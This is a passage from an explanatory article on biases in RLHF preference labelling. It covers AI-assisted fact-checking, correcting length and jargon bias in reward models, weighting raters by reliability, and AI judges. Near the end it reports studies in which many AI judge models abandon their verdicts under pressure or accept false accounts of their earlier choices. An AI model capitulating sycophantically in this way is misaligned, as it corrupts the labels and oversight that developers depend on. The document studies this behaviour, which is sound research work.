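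Another option is to show raters only pairs of answers that are about the same length. Raters then cannot choose by length, so the labels contain no preference for it. However, the reward model must later score answers of different lengths, which these labels do not train it to do. It may not be neutral about length by default, since Wu's reward models favoured longer answers even after training on half-flipped labels. Length-matched pairs would also discard raters' legitimate preferences about how much detail they want.

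### Help with fact-checking

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), most of them at Google DeepMind, tested whether AI assistance makes people better fact-checkers. Their paper, *Human-AI Complementarity*, is part of research on amplified oversight, which uses AI to help people supervise AI systems. They took 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's language model, and compared each verdict on them with the majority view of three specially trained raters.

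Their AI fact-checker split a sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. It did this up to 50 times per sentence, and its confidence was the share of valid runs that agreed with the most common verdict.

The AI was right about 87.7% of the sentences. Online workers without help were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%. Using the human majority's verdict on these 280 sentences and the AI's on the rest gave an overall accuracy of 89.3%.

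Jain and colleagues then gave separate groups of people different parts of the AI's output. These are the results for individuals on the 280 difficult sentences:

| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

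The 45% can be calculated from the other figures in its row. People who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict relied on it too much, doing much better when it was right and much worse when it was wrong. Quotations without a verdict helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. A debate format that showed people one AI argument for each verdict did not help (64.9% overall).

The advantage of quotations may be due to chance. Its p-value was 0.023, but Jain and colleagues compared nine kinds of help with the unassisted group. Even if none of them worked, at least one would have a p-value that low about one time in five.

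When the quotations condition was repeated with enough people to take majority votes, the combined system's accuracy rose from 89.3% to 91.3%. Perfect human verdicts on the 280 sentences would have raised it only to about 93.5%. Practice may explain some of the gain, because the comparison was with first-round ratings and earlier participants could join the repeat.

In a later round, unassisted individuals judged 82.7% of all the sentences correctly, up from 75.1%, either because they had improved or because the weaker ones had left. Quotations no longer gave a significant benefit, and the version with the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made people significantly less accurate than they were without help. A company with experienced raters might therefore gain nothing from an assistant like this one.

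Paying people for accuracy did not solve the problem either. Jain and colleagues offered some people a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their verdicts right. Unassisted accuracy on the difficult sentences went from 67.3% to 68.9%, which could be chance, and over-reliance did not fall. The bonus may have helped on the sentences that the AI got wrong, where unassisted accuracy rose from 61.4% to 67.1%.

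This is good evidence about checking sentences, but preference labelling involves much more text. People in the main assistance experiments checked about 14 sentences an hour, so checking two answers of ten sentences each would take almost an hour and a half. If the AI sent raters only the least certain 15% of sentences, as it did here, they would have about three to check per pair, which would take about 13 minutes. The study also does not show how a rater would weigh a confirmed error against a clearer explanation.

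### Teaching a reward model with rewritten answers

Developers can also leave the labels as they are and correct the reward model. One method is counterfactual augmentation, which adds training pairs that show what an answer would have looked like with one feature changed. Bharadwaj and colleagues, who found that reward models favour vagueness and jargon more than people do, tried it on all five of the features they studied. For jargon, the steps are:

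1. Find training pairs in which neither answer contains jargon.
2. Have GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer with jargon, and change as little else as possible.
3. Add a new pair in which the originally chosen answer beats the rewritten one.
4. Mix in ordinary pairs from the Arena site, so that the new data do not differ too much from normal use.
5. Train the existing reward model further on this mixture.

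Suppose the chosen answer deserves a score 0.85 higher than the rejected one, but the reward model gives the rejected answer a bonus of 1 for jargon. On this new pair the gap is then −0.15 and the training penalty is 0.77. If the bonus falls to zero, the penalty falls to 0.36. If the bonus falls to −1, so that the model marks answers down for jargon, the penalty falls to 0.15. The new pairs therefore keep pushing the bonus down even after it reaches zero.

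The results fit this pattern. On average, the share of test pairs on which the reward models disagreed with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, but it rose for two features:

| Feature | Change in disagreement with people, in points |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 |
| Structure (lists) | +4.7 |

Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the two increases to overcorrection, because the reward models had not originally favoured these two features more than people did. Each feature had only 100 test pairs, so the three small changes may be due to chance, but the improvements for vagueness and jargon are too large for chance to explain. Scores on RewardBench hardly changed, although Bharadwaj and colleagues call it a coarse measure of a reward model's usefulness.

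A developer should measure what people prefer before correcting anything. The method worked well where reward models had a preference that people did not share. It is poorly suited to correcting a shortcut that raters use themselves, because the human votes used as the standard would contain the same shortcut.

### The same method applied to length

Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) focus on length in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, and use rewriting for both diagnosis and training. They took a collection of 699,000 preference pairs and sampled 50,000 in which the preferred answer was clearly longer. GPT-4o-mini then produced some rewrites with the same content at a different length and others with different content at the same length.

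Kim and colleagues tested for length bias using pairs in which a reference reward model scored a long answer, $A$, above a short one, $B$. They shortened $A$ to the length of $B$, kept the meaning of $A$ the same, and scored the pair again with the same model. If $B$ now scored higher, they concluded that $A$ had been winning on length. They counted a pair as biased if more than half of such rewrites reversed the preference, which happened for 47% of the sample. They chose these pairs because the longer answer had won, so the figure does not show how common length bias is in general.

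For each biased pair, Kim and colleagues added a training example in which $B$ beats the shortened $A$. They also added examples in which $A$ beats a version of the same length with worse content, such as missing details. This gave about 412,000 training examples, none labelled by a person. If shortening $A$ removed something useful, the reversal may have been justified, and the example then teaches the model to ignore a real difference. They used a trained classifier to filter out rewrites that changed the meaning, but such a filter will miss some.

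They then retrained an existing reward model on these examples and used the old and new versions to train a small language model:

| | Old reward model | Corrected reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the higher score to a shorter answer that people preferred | 24.9% | 49.3% |
| Average accuracy on RewardBench | 48.6% | 50.6% |
| Trained language model's win rate against Llama-2-7B-chat | 28.5% | 32.6% |
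| The same, adjusted for length | 19.0% | 37.2% |

The corrected model no longer favours length, but despite the large gain in the top row, it does no better than chance at identifying the good short answers. Tossing a coin would score 50% on that test, and always choosing the shorter answer would score 100%. On RewardBench, the model's accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 71.8% to 49.1%, while its accuracy on safety rose from 33.4% to 52.9%. Kim and colleagues describe the new results as more balanced across categories, but all of them are close to 50%.

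The language model's answers became 45% shorter and still won more often, even though the reward model performed at chance on a benchmark. Shortness alone does not explain the wins, because ODIN, an earlier correction method, made answers even shorter and had a win rate of only 11.3%. It is unclear why such a reward model would train a better language model. Perhaps the benchmark's answers differ too much from those the small language model writes. The experiment needs repeating with a reward model that starts out well above chance.

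### How much of the preference for length should go?

The last row of the table uses length-adjusted scoring, much like the style adjustment for the Arena site's rankings. This changes only how developers compare models, but they can use the same idea in training by subtracting a charge for length from the reward:

$$r_{\text{adjusted}} = r - \alpha\,\gamma L$$

Here $L$ is the length of the answer, $\gamma$ is the value that the labels put on each unit of length, and $\alpha$ is the share of that value to remove. Researchers can estimate $\gamma$ from preference labels, but the labels do not contain $\alpha$, because $\gamma$ is a sum:

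$$\gamma = \gamma_{\text{information}} + \gamma_{\text{taste}} + \gamma_{\text{shortcut}}$$

Only the total affects the choices, so every way of dividing it between information, taste and shortcut fits the labels equally well.

At the rate in Scale AI's chat application, 100 extra words add a little under 0.05 to an answer's score. If a reader needs 600 extra words, including them adds about 0.3, enough to win 57% of otherwise even matches. Setting $\alpha$ to 1 removes this advantage completely, so the language model learns to leave those words out, while setting it to 0 lets padding raise the score as much as useful information does.

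Experiments that separate tastes from shortcuts, such as giving raters more time, can narrow down the value of $\alpha$. Collecting more labels of the same kind will not determine it. If a taste persists when raters read carefully, the developer has to decide whether the model should follow it, and the right answer may differ between users.

### Estimating how reliable each rater is

Another approach keeps every label but gives some raters more influence. The usual method adds a reliability, $\beta_s$, for each rater $s$ to the Bradley-Terry model:

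$$P_s(A \text{ chosen over } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta_s(r_A-r_B)}}$$

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) represents effort with a similar parameter, which is 1 for a rater who follows the Bradley-Terry model and 0 for one who labels at random. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) estimates raters' reliability and the scores together. Roughly, such methods estimate the scores from all the labels, give more weight to raters whose choices fit those scores, and repeat with the new weights. A rater who guesses ends up with a reliability near zero and hardly affects the result.

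Weighting raters by how often they agree with the scores works against guessing but can make a shared shortcut worse. Suppose seven of ten raters always choose the longer answer, three always choose the better one, and the longer answer is better in half of all pairs. In the other half, the longer answer wins by seven votes to three, so the scores follow length. The seven then always agree with the scores, while the three agree only half the time, so the method treats the three as guessers and nearly ignores their labels. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* notes that its method does not model irrelevant influences such as an item's position, which the earlier FactorBT model includes.

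A more basic ambiguity arises when reliability can be negative, as it is for someone who systematically picks the worse answer. Reversing every score and every reliability leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the labels alone cannot show whether the scores are reversed. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) points out that a system trained on the reversed scores would pursue the opposite goal. Developers can rule out the reversed scores by assuming that most raters are better than chance, or by including golden questions, which have known answers but are not easy to write about taste, as they are about facts.

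These methods can do harm when raters have unusual tastes. Movva and colleagues estimated that 18% of people in one dataset preferred paragraphs to lists. On pairs that differ only in format, those people would disagree with the majority almost every time. A model that allows negative reliability would count their votes for paragraphs as evidence for lists. Removing raters whose own labels seem inconsistent carries a similar risk, because it may exclude people who draw finer distinctions than others.

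*PEBS* (2026) objects that a reward model trained on pooled labels fits an average rater who may not match any real person. It adjusts the shared score for each rater with a multiplier and an offset, and pulls both towards the group's values so that a few odd labels do not have too much influence. This can represent a rater with weaker preferences than others. But multiplying all scores by the same positive number keeps the answers in the same order, so the adjustment does not capture a preference for paragraphs when the shared score favours lists.

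Differences in taste are also hard to recover from ordinary labels. If each person gives one label and 60% choose $A$, everyone may lean slightly towards $A$, or 60% may strongly prefer $A$ and 40% strongly prefer $B$. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that pairwise choices alone cannot identify such a mixture of preferences, and that researchers need rankings of three or more answers.

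A developer can also train AI raters to estimate what share of people would prefer each answer, as *Judging with Confidence* (2025) does, so that a 60–40 split is kept rather than reduced to the majority's choice. But this also preserves the effect of shortcuts. If 60% of raters choose an answer only because it is longer, a perfect AI rater of this kind will predict 60%.

### Replacing raters with AI judges

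AI judges do not get tired, and developers can run them on every pair. Wu used a version of the swap experiment to test whether they are also steadier than people. Fifteen language models each judged 200 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF and explained their choices. In one condition, the next message congratulated the model as if it had chosen the answer it rejected, and asked it to elaborate. In another, the message correctly stated the model's choice but said that the other answer was much better and that the model should reconsider.

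Nine of the fifteen models almost always corrected the calmly stated mistake and accepted it in at most 1.5% of cases. The other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33.0% of cases. Under explicit pressure, the median model switched to the other answer 91.4% of the time. This median covers only thirteen models because a coding error spoiled the pressure condition for the other two.

The calm condition was much easier for the models than the swap was for people. Each model still had both answers, its choice and its explanation in the conversation, while Wu's human participants saw a single answer on a new page. In a further test where the models gave only their choice, with no explanation, four accepted the false account significantly more often, one of them 51.7% of the time, up from 1.5%. Six still corrected it almost every time. Wu concludes that some models were only checking the question against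 their own earlier text, while others reread the answers.

Wu found that weak preferences made models more likely to accept the false account. This finding needs some caution because he counted a preference as weak when it disagreed with the human label, which does not measure how strongly the model favoured an answer.

In automatic labelling, the judge normally gives one verdict and nobody challenges it, so the 91.4% does not mean that nine in ten AI labels are wrong. The result matters more if a developer asks a judge to confirm its verdicts or lets people challenge them. It can be sensible for a judge to change its verdict when the two answers are close in quality, but here the message gave no argument for the other answer.

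Wu's fifteen models, which include GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, are well behind the strongest models of October 2026, so these rates may not apply to current judges. Newer work suggests that pressure is still a problem. *Jagged Judges* (2026) cites a study from the same year in which models eventually abandoned even basic facts during a hostile conversation. The paper adds that most research on such compliance is about models acting as assistants, not as judges.

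There is better recent evidence on surface features. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) compared language-model judges from 2024 and 2026 with a cheaper kind called typed decision models. The 2026 language models had almost no tendency to favour an answer because of its position, a clear improvement on earlier judges and perhaps on human raters. But all five still had a verbosity bias and responded to sentiment and appeals to authority. The typed decision models were more biased overall, though only three of them had a verbosity bias.

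Smaller models can be far less reliable judges. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) attached meaningless labels to pairs of summaries that a good judge should mostly have called ties. With a basic prompt, the judges never declared a tie. A Mistral model chose the same side in all 1,000 comparisons, and a Gemma model did so in 960 of them.

Adding more AI judges may not help much, because they tend to make the same mistakes. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, the prompts that made typed decision models change their verdicts were largely the same ones that affected the 2026 language models (correlation 0.95). The paper also cites Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), who examined the rubric-grading errors that one typed decision model was most confident about and found that about 96% of the language models' verdicts repeated them. A majority vote among such judges would therefore confirm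 those errors.
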